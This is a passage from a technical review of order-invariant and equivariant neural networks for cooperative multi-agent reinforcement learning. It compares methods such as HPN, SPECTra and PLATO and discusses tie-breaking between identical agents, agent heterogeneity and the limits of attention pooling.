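Hao and colleagues contrast this design with Deep Sets, which processes every unit with one shared layer. HPN's input layer is still a Deep Sets encoder with $\phi(x) = xW(x)$, so its advantage is a more flexible $\phi$, which can make a large difference. If the shared layer is linear, the sum preserves only totals, so two enemies with 10 and 90 points of health give the same sum as two with 50 each. With $\phi(x) = x^2$, the first pair gives 8,200 and the second 5,000.

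A second design, DPN, learns to sort the units into a fixed order before an ordinary network processes them. It also performed well, but less reliably. Two identical units must go into different slots with different weights, and the same unit can go into different slots depending on which others are present.

Each method had five training runs of 10 million steps, and the baseline was a carefully tuned version of QMIX. QMIX with HPN reached a median win rate of 100% in almost all hard and very hard battles. In 5m_vs_6m, it reached 80% with about a quarter of the data the baseline needed. *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) extends the tests to SMACv2 (a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark), simulated football and particle tasks, and reports gains there too.

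In the 2022 experiments, QMIX with a Deep Sets or graph network input surprisingly did worse than plain QMIX, and it won almost no games in two very hard battles. Hao and colleagues blame the limited capacity of the shared layer. A proof in the 2023 paper suggests another cause. If the input layer is invariant and the rest of the network is unchanged, every output is invariant, including the attack values. For example, if the weakest enemy is first in one list and second in another, the network gives "attack enemy 1" the same value in both cases, although the action has a different target.

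An ablation supports this explanation. Adding HPN's equivariant output layer to the Deep Sets version made it perform better than plain QMIX. It still did worse than the full HPN, so the richer input layer also helps. A robot policy that receives only an invariant summary would have the same problem with an action such as "follow robot 2", because it also needs the individual robots' vectors to determine which robot that is.

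### Shuffling the data

Shuffling trains a network to be invariant to input order without changing its architecture. The training program presents the same situation in different orders, each time with the same target value.

Shuffling produced inconsistent results. It made little difference in cooperative navigation. In a task where six agents push a ball, it lowered the reward from −562 to −673, while the invariant critic reached −402. With 100 predators, it raised the reward from 19,894 to 28,741, but the invariant critic reached 99,391. Hao and colleagues found that shuffling improved QMIX in two StarCraft battles, but training became unstable and collapsed in the other three. The two gains may have come partly from extra training, because the method makes additional updates on the shuffled data.

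Hao and colleagues argue that shuffling is inefficient because the shuffled copies contain no new information about the game. Value learning can make the problem worse, because the network's own outputs are part of its training targets. The toy critic in the first section returned values between 1.7 and 2.3 for six orderings of one situation. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the preceding step would range from 1.53 to 2.07 depending on the ordering, while an invariant critic would give the same target for every ordering.

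### SPECTra

HPN adds up the contributions of all visible units, so the weight of one unit cannot depend on which others are present. *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) replaces the sum with attention. The agent's own vector is the only query, and all visible units supply keys and values. In a battle of ten against ten, an agent that observes all 20 units computes 20 scores per head, compared with 400 for full self-attention. The result is invariant to the order of the units for the same reason as attention pooling. Inner products between the agent's vector and each unit's vector then give equivariant attack values.

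SPECTra also changes the mixing network. HPN with QMIX uses an ordinary mixing network, so the team value can still depend on the order of the agents. SPECTra generates the mixing weights with a network based on the Set Transformer, which makes the team value invariant to that order.

Park and colleagues tested SPECTra on SMACv2, which randomises unit types and starting positions, in battles with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side. They compared it with HPN and with UPDeT, a transformer policy from 2021 that uses full self-attention. The full version of SPECTra performed best overall. However, the paper shows win rates only as smoothed learning curves, without the number of training runs, so the size and reliability of its lead are hard to judge.

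A larger network cannot explain this lead. The table gives the number of weights, in thousands, for battles between Protoss armies.

| Battle | SPECTra | HPN with QMIX | UPDeT with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 72.9 | 144.5 | 80.9 |
| 10 against 10 | 72.9 | 189.8 | 125.9 |
| 20 against 20 | 72.9 | 309.1 | 244.6 |

UPDeT's performance fell sharply in the largest battles. Park and colleagues had to reduce the training batch from 128 to 32 and then 10 as the battles grew, so these tests differed in batch size as well as team size. A later section covers how attention changes as the set grows.

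The football results are weaker evidence. They cover three small exercises, with HPN as the only baseline. Park and colleagues rebuilt HPN for football because its football code was not public. To combine the values of passing to different teammates, they used the maximum in HPN and the mean in SPECTra, which adds another difference between the systems.

### A central policy that treats all agents alike

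Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace decentralised execution with a single controller that receives every agent's observation and chooses all the actions. They motivate this with a warehouse in which robot A should collect shelf 1 if robot B is near shelf 2, and shelf 2 otherwise. If A's observation does not include B's position, no policy based on that observation alone can be right in both cases.

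An equivariant network's output for one agent can depend on that agent's own row and on the set of all rows. Xu and colleagues use a simple form of this in each layer:

$$h_i' = v(h_i) + \tanh\!\Big(u\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j\Big)\Big),$$

where $v$ and $u$ are small networks that all agents share. The second term is the same for every agent, so A cannot give C more weight in it than B does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot approximate every equivariant function. In exchange, it stays small and has no weights tied to the team size. The tanh limits the influence of the shared term, because an agent's own observation often matters most for its action.

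Xu and colleagues applied the design to several existing methods and report significant improvements on particle tasks, StarCraft and the warehouse benchmark. In the warehouse, it matched the best existing systems. The central controller has information that the decentralised baselines lack when they act, so these gains do not measure the value of equivariance. A fair test of the architecture would compare it with an ordinary central network that has the same observations. They include such a network as a feasibility check, but their main comparisons are with decentralised methods.

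### How much of the gain comes from invariance

Two complete systems usually differ in several ways at once. The ablations by Hao and colleagues and by Park and colleagues are more informative than comparisons between such systems because they change fewer things.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX with a larger network | Size only | No gain, sometimes a loss |
| QMIX with shuffled data | Training data and number of updates | Better in two battles, collapse in three |
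| Deep Sets input with an equivariant output layer added | Symmetry of the attack values | Large gain |
| HPN instead of that Deep Sets version | Richer encoding of each unit, same symmetry | Further gain |
| SPECTra's agent network instead of HPN's | Attention instead of a sum, same symmetry | Gain |
| SPECTra's mixing network instead of the ordinary one | Symmetry, structure and size of the mixing network | Gain |

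HPN's lead over QMIX is therefore unlikely to come from extra size. Even among networks with the same symmetry, the encoding of each unit and the use of attention affect performance, so the full lead of HPN or SPECTRa over QMIX cannot be attributed to order-invariance.

The last row comes closest to testing an invariant team summary, but the new mixing network also has a different architecture, and its internal width equals the number of agents instead of a fixed 32. One sentence in the paper describes the intermediate version differently, but the settings table supports the comparison given here.

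More attention does not always help either. In five-against-five battles, Park and colleagues replaced their single-query attention with full self-attention followed by mean pooling. The new version was still permutation-invariant but learned less well, possibly because averaging the vectors of all the units diluted the acting agent's point of view.

Parameter sharing here can mean sharing one policy network among all agents or sharing weights across the rows of one network's input. The first is already common in the baselines, as Xu and colleagues note, so it probably does not explain the gains. The second is how these designs achieve their symmetry, and none of these experiments separates the effect of sharing weights from the effect of symmetry.

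A cleaner test would average an ordinary critic's outputs over every ordering of the agents, as in the previous section. This leaves the architecture and number of weights unchanged and adds only invariance. It requires six evaluations for three agents and 24 for four, which is practical for small teams. But Liu and colleagues found no significant gain with three agents, so the test might need at least five or six, which would require 120 or 720 evaluations.

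### Accepting a new team size and performing well at it

A set encoder trained with three robots can process 30 without any change to its weights. It may still perform poorly on the larger team if its later layers receive summaries unlike any they received in training.

Suppose a network is trained only on teams of three robots, each reporting a distance drawn at random between 0 and 1. With 30 robots, the average sum rises from 1.5 to 15, far outside the training range, and the expected maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.97. The mean stays at 0.5 on average, but its standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.05, so a mean of 0.6, unremarkable for three robots, is fairly unusual for 30. The network's layers had no data from which to learn this. Attention weights also change with the size of the set, as a later section explains.

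The best behaviour can also change with team size. Three robots can each take the nearest free landmark with little risk of collision, while 30 in the same space may need to queue.

Xu and colleagues chose mean pooling partly because they expected it to generalise better across team sizes, but they left transferring a trained network to future work. Liu and colleagues trained a new system for every team size. Their results for 200 agents show that the method can learn with a large team, but they don't show that a critic trained with a few agents is accurate for many.

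Some systems contain other parts that depend on team size. HPN with QMIX has 45,280 more weights for ten Protoss units than for five. Replacing the mixing network with a plain sum of the agents' values reduces the difference to 320, so nearly all the growth is in the mixing network. The agents can act without that network, but they need a suitable one to continue the same training in a larger team.

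### Continuing training in a larger team

SPECTra has no weights tied to team size, so training can move from small battles to large ones without replacing any part of the network. Park and colleagues tested such a curriculum by running the first 30% of SPECTra's training in five-against-five battles and the rest in the target battle. This version performed better than one trained only in the target battle.

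Park and colleagues also compared how well SPECTra, HPN and UPDeT transfer from five units to ten. In one test, both battles used Protoss units. In the other, the agents learned with Terran units and then controlled Zerg units, which have different abilities. They report that SPECTra performed well in both tests.

These tests double the team size. The paper reports the results as learning curves and does not state that the agents played the larger battles without further training, so the results are best read as evidence of a useful starting point for more training. The battles of 20 against 20 were part of the main comparison between systems, not the transfer test.

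The comparison with the baselines also favours SPECTra because it can reuse all its weights when moving from five units to ten. In the ten-unit version of HPN with QMIX, at least 45,280 weights have no counterpart in the five-unit version and have to start untrained, as do about 45,000 weights in UPDeT with QMIX. SPECTra's faster start therefore does not necessarily mean that it learned a more general way to fight.

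### Unknown partners

A team can also change because some members follow unfamiliar policies. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study a controller that directs some members of a team while the others act on their own. Their transformer, MAT-NAHT, reads the recent observations and actions of the agents it controls. It must infer the other agents' behavior from their effects on those observations.

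The test used one StarCraft battle, three stalkers against five zealots. MAT-NAHT controlled one or two of the stalkers, with the number drawn at random each episode. Partners came from teams trained with five different algorithms. The main baseline was POAM, in which each agent learns its own policy and an explicit model of its teammates. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave POAM's critic the observations of all controlled agents.

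Over five training runs, MAT-NAHT earned higher average returns than this baseline with all five types of test partner. It also converged in less than half as many training steps. When Wang and colleagues removed the history of observations and actions, MAT-NAHT's returns fell and it learned about as fast as the baseline. They suggest that a single observation is not enough to tell one type of partner from another, which is also why an agent with a partial view needs a belief.

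The result is little evidence of transfer to new team sizes, since the total number of agents was always three and training already included both numbers of controlled agents. The test partners were new, but they came from the same five types as the training partners. MetaMind's swapped-teammate test also changed a partner without changing the team size.

MAT-NAHT is also not order-invariant, because it adds learned position vectors to its input and chooses the controlled agents' actions one at a time in a fixed, arbitrary order. A transformer can therefore handle a varying number of agents and unfamiliar partners without order invariance, at least in a team of three. The study does not include an order-invariant version, so it cannot show whether order invariance would help.

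### PLATO: four statistics and a changing list of tasks

As the first section mentioned, *PLATO* summarises a team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature. It does not apply attention to the agents. A small network turns these statistics into a query $q$, which the policy compares with a key $k_x$ for each available task:

$$u_x = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(W_K k_x + W_q q).$$

A softmax over the scores gives the probability of choosing each task or doing nothing. A new task adds one score. The ratio of two existing tasks' probabilities is $\exp(u_x - u_{x'})$, so for a fixed query it does not depend on which other tasks are available.

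The test domain is a grid of fires with firefighters at fixed positions. Putting out a fire earns a reward, and letting it burn out brings an equal penalty. Firefighters leave temporarily when they run out of suppressant. In the hardest setting, fires start at random and spread, and refills succeed only 60% of the time.

PLATO did well when it was trained and tested on the same grid. On a 3×3 grid with three firefighters, it scored 80.5 in the hardest setting, against 47.2 for the best of three learned baselines. On a 4×4 grid with six firefighters, it scored 149.4, against 74.4 for the best learned baseline and 80.6 for a simple rule that always attacks the strongest fire.

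The tests without retraining used a larger grid with more fires but kept the same three firefighters. They measure transfer to new places and more tasks, but provide no evidence about larger teams. The number of active firefighters falls and recovers during an episode, so the policy has operated with fewer than three, but never with more.

The table shows the average reward after training on a 2×3 grid with two initial fires. The 3×3 test grid had five initial fires and the 4×4 grid had seven. DICG, DGN and MOHITO are learned baselines that represent relationships between agents or tasks as graphs.

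| Test grid | Fires | PLATO | DICG | DGN | MOHITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | Start at random | 80.8 | 60.6 | 51.8 | 24.4 |
| 3×3 | Start at random and spread | 5.0 | 25.3 | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| 4×4 | Start at random | 64.1 | 59.0 | 39.6 | −13.2 |
| 4×4 | Start at random and spread | 13.7 | 48.7 | 44.9 | 23.2 |

PLATO led when fires only started at random. When they also spread, it fell behind two of the baselines on the 3×3 grid and all three on the 4×4 grid. Its score of 5.0 on the 3×3 grid was far below the 80.5 it earned after training on a grid of that size, although the two tests had different starting fires. Among policies trained on the 3×3 grid, PLATO led on a 5×5 grid with eight initial fires in all three settings where fires or firefighters could come and go. On a 4×4 grid with seven initial fires, DICG led in two of those settings.

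PLATO's weakness was partly due to its encoder's lack of memory. When the researchers added a recurrent network to the encoder, PLATO's score in the hardest setting rose from 5.0 to 18.5 on the 3×3 grid and from 13.7 to 38.0 on the 4×4 grid. Both improved scores were still below DICG's. Every training episode also began with the same arrangement of fires, which may have led the policy to rely on details of that arrangement.

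Each PLATO result combines 50 test episodes at each of three checkpoints, all from a single training run. The significance tests therefore account for chance variation between episodes but not for variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

The main algorithm summarises the team with the four statistics, though an appendix analyses a version that uses attention. The experiments compare encoders and scoring rules, but they do not remove any of the statistics or replace them with attention over the agents. PLATO's results therefore show that a system with this simple summary can outperform several graph-based methods on familiar grids, but not that the summary is the reason.

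## Roles, ties and agents that all act alike

Order-invariant networks learn from less data because they treat identical robots alike. This is a disadvantage when the robots have to do different things, such as going to different landmarks.

### Identical inputs give identical actions

Suppose robots A and B hold the same belief vector, so the first two rows of $X$ are equal. Let $P$ be the permutation matrix that exchanges those rows. Then $PX = X$, and any equivariant policy network $f$ satisfies

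$$f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X).$$

Exchanging the first two rows of the output therefore leaves it unchanged, so the two rows must be equal. Each row is a probability distribution over actions, which means A and B choose every action with the same probability. Xu and colleagues use this argument in deriving their central policy. Training cannot change the result, because it follows from the symmetry alone.

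The same thing happens when each robot runs its own copy of a shared policy network on its belief vector and the team summary, because A and B have the same belief vector and an invariant fusion module gives them the same summary. An invariant critic does not cause this problem, because it only estimates the team's value, and the policies can still use other information to treat the robots differently.

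Robots that share a belief network have the same belief vector if they have had the same history. This can easily happen at the start of an episode in a simulated grid world. Real sensors are noisy, so exact ties are rare, but a smooth network gives nearly the same probabilities for nearly the same inputs. If A is one centimetre west of B, the network's output has to change sharply within that centimetre to send A west and B east.

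### What a tie costs

Suppose $N$ robots with identical inputs must each take a different one of $N$ landmarks. Each robot chooses landmark $k$ with the same probability $p_k$, independently of the others. There are $N!$ ways to assign the robots to the landmarks, and each has probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N$. This product is largest when every $p_k$ equals $1/N$, so

$$\Pr(\text{all different}) = N!\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N \;\le\; \frac{N!}{N^N}.$$

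The limit is 0.5 for two robots, 0.222 for three, 0.094 for four and 0.0004 for ten. Robots that always take their most probable action never succeed, because they all go to the same landmark. A central controller that assigns the landmarks always succeeds, so the failures come from choosing independently.

Private random numbers do not help break the tie, because the robots' choices are still independent and have the same distribution. A shared random number does not help either, because the robots' inputs are still identical. Each robot needs its own number and has to know how that number compares with the others'.

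The loss is smaller if the robots can try again. Three robots that all choose again after every failure need 4.5 rounds on average, but the average falls to about 2.6 if a robot that is alone at a landmark stays there. The robots then need to detect one another, and a collision must not do lasting damage.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with an even larger loss. Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward only if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse. The best policy shared by all agents earns $2/2^N$ of the optimum, which is 0.2% for ten agents. These agents are not exchangeable, because the reward depends on which agents are in each half. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents tossing coins would succeed 24.6% of the time. Most of the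 loss therefore comes from not telling the agents which half they are in.

### Action collapse

Trained agents can also act alike when their inputs differ. Thakur and Singhal studied this failure, called action collapse, in the cooperative navigation task. They started with the order-sensitive policy that controls all the agents, described in the section on set encoders. To make it less sensitive to order, they added the equivariance error $E$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the training loss.

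They measured two things besides the reward. Disagreement is the share of agents whose preferred action changes when the list is reordered. The same-action share is the fraction of time steps on which all agents prefer the same action. The results for three agents are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the return. The results for four agents come from a single run per setting.

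| Agents | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Return | Disagreement | Same-action share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | −34.67 ± 4.45 | 0.498 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −41.75 ± 6.24 | 0.196 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −34.13 ± 17.13 | 0.112 | 0.878 |
| 4 | None | −58.43 | 0.331 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | −64.99 | 0.369 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −43.12 | 0.121 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −66.65 | 0.310 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −28.04 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
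| 4 | 0.05 | −82.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

With three agents, the mild penalty reduced disagreement from 0.498 to 0.196 but raised the same-action share from 0.187 to 0.739. A network can lower the penalty by ignoring list positions, which is the intended effect, or by giving all agents similar outputs. If it gives every agent the same output in every situation, its equivariance error is zero. A test of order-invariance should therefore also measure how often the agents act alike.

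Thakur and Singhal also recorded the number of different actions the agents took at each step, divided by the team size. This measure of diversity is 1/3 when three agents all act alike. It fell from 0.649 without the penalty to 0.425 with the mild one and 0.378 with the stronger one.

The study does not show that collapse lowers the reward. With three agents, the average return was almost the same with the stronger penalty as with none, although it varied far more between runs. With four agents, the policies trained with weights of 0.01 and 0.05 chose a single action for every agent at every step. One had the highest return in the table, −28.04, and the other had the lowest. According to the paper's text, the weight of 0.0005 gave the best return, but its return of −43.12 is worse than −28.04.

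The paper does not name the actions that these two policies repeated. The agents may have stood still under one policy and driven away from the landmarks under the other. If standing still earned −28.04, the other four-agent policies had not learned to do better than that.

The evidence comes from one task and few training runs. With four agents, the same-action share rises and falls irregularly as the penalty increases from zero to 0.001, so chance probably explains much of the variation. The penalised network also had identity and position codes. An encoder that is equivariant by construction has no equivariance error to penalise, so the penalty would not push it towards identical outputs. Thakur and Singhal suggest such an encoder as a possible solution but did not test one.

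They tested an extra term that rewards differences between the agents' action probabilities. Added to the stronger penalty, it reduced the same-action share only from 0.878 to 0.826, and the average return fell to −48.16. Forcing agents to differ can also be wrong, for example when every robot has its own free landmark to the north and they should all go north.

### Random numbers that the team shares

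Agents can break a tie if each draws a random number and sends it to the others. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds this into an attention network. Each agent draws a new number between 0 and 1 at every time step, and the network masks each agent's lower-numbered teammates. The agent with the highest number therefore attends to no teammates, and the agent with the lowest attends to all of them. Every agent still attends to all the tasks.

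Attaching the numbers to the belief vectors makes the agents' inputs differ, so the proof about identical inputs no longer applies. The network can remain equivariant because each number moves with its agent when the list is reordered. Over many draws, every robot is equally likely to get each role.

Patil and colleagues base the design on a 1980 theorem by Angluin, which states that identical processors cannot break a tie deterministically. They also prove how well identical players can do if each broadcasts $k$ random bits. The best probability that they all choose different actions equals the probability that all their numbers differ:

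$$\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{2^k}\right).$$

If each robot draws a random 8-bit number, the chance that all the numbers differ is 98.8% for three robots and 83.7% for ten. With 16-bit numbers, it is 99.9% for ten robots. A team that already exchanges belief vectors could therefore add a tie-breaker with very little extra communication.

In their simplest experiment, agents earn a reward only if they all choose different actions. Simultaneous policies without the random mask succeeded about 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three, as the formula predicts. With the mask, they succeeded 100% of the time in both cases. Replacing the mask with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, brought the rates back to 50% and 22%.

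Agents given random numbers don't necessarily learn to use them. A policy trained with two agents and three actions never succeeded when a third agent joined. With five agents and five actions, training failed even with a more informative reward. Random play succeeds only 3.8% of the time in that game, so the agents rarely encounter success.

Tie-breaking also matters less when the agents' situations already differ. In a task where agents collect food from random locations, a version without the mask did about as well as the full method. In StarCraft, Patil and colleagues trained on a battle with two stalkers and three zealots, then tested on one with three stalkers and five zealots. The masked policy won 49.7% of the larger battles, while the version with no mask and the version with dropout won none. But on the training battle, the masked policy won 83.2% and the other two won 100%.

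The mask compares the agents' current numbers, which they redraw at every step, so each agent needs every teammate's latest message. This conflicts with Patil and colleagues' argument that their method tolerates communication delays because it does not rely on synchronised communication. Redrawing the numbers could also make robots change roles before they reach their landmarks. Keeping the same numbers for a whole episode would avoid this and require only one broadcast.

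### Identity codes and separate networks

A simpler way to break ties is to include a permanent number in each robot's input. Robot 1 can then learn to go west and robot 2 to go east without exchanging messages. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this agent indication and traces its use with shared deep networks to 2016 and 2017.

The network still ignores list order if each code stays with its robot, but it can now treat the robots differently. This loses some of the savings from order-invariance, because the network may have to learn separately what to do when robots 1 and 2 trade places. A fixed division of labour is also fragile, because a robot that breaks down leaves its role empty, and a new robot has a code the network has never seen. Assigning the codes at random in each episode would discourage permanent roles, but the team would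 then need a way to assign the codes.

Codes can also affect learning. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing them made the agents' policies fully symmetric. The paper reports that the learning updates then lost diversity and amplified small disturbances, which left the agents uncoordinated.

Separate networks let agents differ more than codes do. Kuba and colleagues used their example of the two halves to argue against sharing one network, and developed HAPPO, which trains a separate policy for each agent. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) later compared HAPPO with MAPPO, which shares one network among all agents. In a StarCraft battle with 25 identical marines per side, HAPPO won 0.6% of games and MAPPO won 100% after the same amount of training.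 Wen and colleagues point out that a shared network can learn from the experience of all 25 marines. HAPPO did better than MAPPO on a simulated running robot whose agents control different joints, where experience from a thigh is of little use to a foot.

### Choosing actions in sequence

The Multi-Agent Transformer of Wen and colleagues breaks ties by letting agents choose one after another. An encoder applies self-attention to all the agents' observations. A decoder then produces the actions in some order $i_1, \dots, i_N$, and each choice depends on the choices before it:

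$$a_{i_m} \sim \pi\big(\,\cdot \mid \hat o_{i_1}, \dots, \hat o_{i_N},\; a_{i_1}, \dots, a_{i_{m-1}}\big),$$

where $\hat o_{i}$ is the encoder's output for agent $i$. If A has chosen the western landmark, B's input includes that choice and B can go east. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that policies of this kind can learn every solution of the game in which all agents must choose different actions. With $N$ agents and $N$ actions, there are $N!$ solutions.

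The training method relies on the advantage, which measures how much better a choice is than the average under the current policy. The advantage of the whole team's action equals the sum of the agents' advantages, provided that each agent's is calculated with the earlier choices fixed:

$$A(o, a_{i_1}, \dots, a_{i_N}) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A_{i_m}\big(o,\; a_{i_1}, \dots, a_{i_{m-1}},\; a_{i_m}\big).$$

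Suppose robots A and B each choose between a west and an east landmark at random, and earn a reward of 1 if they choose different landmarks and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5. If A chooses west, the expected reward is still 0.5, so A's advantage is 0. If B then chooses east, the reward rises to 1, so B's advantage is 0.5. The two advantages add up to 0.5, the advantage of the joint action. Each agent can therefore look for an improvement among its own actions. Ten agents with five actions each would consider 50 options in total instead of nearly ten million joint actions.

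The theorem holds for any order, and Wen and colleagues reshuffle the order at every training iteration. But the actions can still depend on which order is used, so the policy is not equivariant. In Patil and colleagues' game, the Multi-Agent Transformer succeeded 100% of the time with two and three agents. But Patil and colleagues object that identical agents without a controller must first agree on an order, which is itself a tie-breaking problem. Shared random numbers would solve this problem and make each agent equally likely to choose first.

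Choosing actions in sequence also takes time. During training, the network can process all the actions in parallel because they are already recorded. When the team acts, it needs $N$ decoding steps, and if each robot ran its own copy of the network, it would have to receive the choices of all earlier robots before it could act.

Wen and colleagues compared their system, in which agents choose actions in turn, with a version in which each agent has its own decentralised policy. The sequential version had a higher win rate in ten of 15 StarCraft battles and an equal one in the other five. The largest gap was 100% to 86.9%, in the battle with 25 marines per side. The sequential version also had access to every agent's observations when choosing actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of taking turns. MAPPO's agents act simultaneously and also won 100% of the 25-marine battles,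 so taking turns was not necessary for that result.

### When agents really differ

If the robots are not identical, treating them alike can give wrong answers even without a tie. In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) define two agents as having the same type if exchanging them, with a matching relabelling of states, actions and observations, preserves the value of every policy the team could follow. This holds whenever the exchange leaves the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards unchanged. That condition is simpler to check but stricter than necessary, because some changes in the transition probabilities do not affect any policy's value.

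Sharing a reward does not make agents interchangeable. In an example by Wang and Lawry, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward equal to the first agent's choice. The joint action (1, 0) earns 1 and (0, 1) earns 0, but an invariant critic without identity information must give both the same value. If they are equally common, its best estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 each time.

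Even when all agents have the same type, a problem may not be fully permutation invariant. Suppose robot A can pass parts only to robot B, B only to robot C, and C only to A. Rotating the three roles leaves the problem unchanged, so all three robots have the same type. But if A is holding a part, B is full and C is empty, A cannot pass its part on. If B is empty and C is full instead, it can. A fusion module that receives only the labels "holding", "full" and "empty" cannot distinguish these cases.

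A designer can fix both examples by putting the missing information into each agent's own vector, such as "my choice sets the reward" or "I pass parts to B". The general argument is short. Let $z_i$ describe everything that makes agent $i$ different, and replace its local state $s_i$ by the pair $(s_i, z_i)$. If the same rules of motion and reward apply to every agent once its description is known, then

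$$T\big(P(s,z), P\mathbf{a}, P(s',z)\big) = T\big((s,z), \mathbf{a}, (s',z)\big), \qquad R\big(P(s,z), P\mathbf{a}\big) = R\big((s,z), \mathbf{a}\big).$$

Each description moves with its agent, so the exchangeability condition holds again. An omitted difference, such as a worn wheel, would still cause errors.

Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Bodies*, tested such descriptions on teams of simulated humanoids that carry a table together. Their system, MorphHOI, uses one policy for 320 training bodies that differ in height, mass, strength and joints. Each body has a description of 62 numbers, including its limb proportions, strength and working joints. The success rates in the table are percentages averaged over teams of two, four and eight.

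| Information about the bodies | Training bodies | New bodies |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 80.5 | 76.5 |
| Identity code for each body | 84.0 | Not possible |
| Own description only | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Own and teammates' descriptions | 93.0 | 89.8 |

Identity codes improved results less than a third as much as descriptions did, and they cannot represent a body that was absent from training. Descriptions let the policy apply what it learned to similar bodies. This requires varied training data, since the success rate on new bodies was 78.0% after training on 20 bodies and 89.8% after training on 320. Training on 640 brought no further gain. The results are averages over three evaluation seeds, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

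Each agent also needs to receive its own description. When Cao and colleagues gave each agent a teammate's description instead, the success rate fell from 93.0% to 71.2%, below the 80.5% of the policy trained without descriptions. Random errors as large as the normal variation between bodies did much less harm, lowering the success rate only to 89.6%.

Body descriptions cannot break a tie between identical robots in identical positions, but descriptions of roles can help when the positions differ. MorphHOI uses all the agents' positions, movements and bodies to calculate which part of the table each agent should hold, then uses the result to guide attention. Removing this guidance lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 84.2%. The calculation has a unique best solution and treats the agents symmetrically, so it would give two agents with identical data the same share of every contact point.

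Sometimes the differences between agents matter only in certain situations, and the designer does not know which. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) might help, although it concerns symmetries in general. It trains an equivariant network and an unconstrained one to predict what happens next. Where their predictions differ, a learned gate switches the value estimate and the policy from equivariant networks to unconstrained ones. A robot team could then avoid learning most situations separately for different orderings of the robots, but it would still have to do so for the exceptions.

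## What a weighted average of beliefs cannot represent

Attention pooling can lose information even when the agents are exchangeable and have no roles to divide up. It returns a weighted average of their vectors, which does not show how many vectors were averaged. Independent sightings of a free landmark by two robots are stronger evidence than a sighting by one, but attention pooling can produce the same summary in both cases.

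### One witness or two

Suppose agent $j$ has score $s_j$ and value $v_j$, and replace every agent by $m$ identical copies. The top and bottom of the softmax average both grow by a factor of $m$:

$$\frac{\sum_j m\,e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j m\,e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The summary is therefore the same with and without the copies. Self-attention before pooling does not change this. Each agent's output there is also a softmax average over the set, so the copies do not affect it, and an agent's copies remain identical to one another. Feed-forward and normalisation steps preserve this because they treat each row separately. The same holds at every layer, so adding layers, heads or seed vectors does not make the summary depend on the copies.

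With a prior of 0.5, one robot with a belief of 0.6 justifies a fused belief of 0.6. Ten robots with independent evidence of the same strength justify 0.983, because their odds multiply to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If all ten send the same vector, the encoder gives the same output as it would for one robot, regardless of training.

The proof applies only when the whole set is copied exactly. Adding a second copy of A to a team of A and B changes the proportions, so the average can change. The proof also doesn't apply when agents have distinct identifiers. If two robots attach the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) to their readings, the labels average to (0.5, 0.5), and later layers can recover the number of robots from that average. Sensor noise also makes the vectors differ, but such slight differences help little here, just as they help little in breaking ties.

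### Why attention has trouble counting

*Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2019) describes this failure in systems that answer questions about pictures. A detector turns the picture into a set of objects, each with a feature vector. Attention gives a single star all the weight and two identical stars 0.5 each, so the weighted average is the same vector in both cases. Several rounds of attention do not help. The score of one star does not depend on the others, so no round can pick out one star and leave the next for later.

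If the team size $N$ is fixed, the network can multiply a proportion by $N$ to get a count, but the better attention filters out irrelevant agents, the less the summary reflects the proportion. Suppose a team always has three robots. Those that have seen a free landmark have value 1 and score $g$, and the others have value 0 and score 0. With $g = 0$, the summary is 0.333 for one sighting and 0.667 for two. With $g = 5$, it is 0.987 and 0.997, and a later layer could easily fail to separate these values.

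Zhang's solution is to count from the attention weights before normalising them to sum to 1. The counting module treats detections as points in a graph and connects every point to every point, including itself. $V$ points have $V^2$ connections, so the square root of the number of connections gives the count. The module also uses the overlap between detections to discount duplicates.

The same calculation works for robots. Suppose A has its own reading, while B and C report a shared one. The module removes the two connections between B and C and gives B and C a factor of 1/2 each, as duplicates. The four connections between A and the other two then contribute 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the three self-connections contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The total is 4, and its square root is 2, the number of separate readings. In pictures, the module identifies duplicates by their overlapping boxes, so robots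 would have to send something equivalent, such as identifiers for their readings.

### Keeping the count

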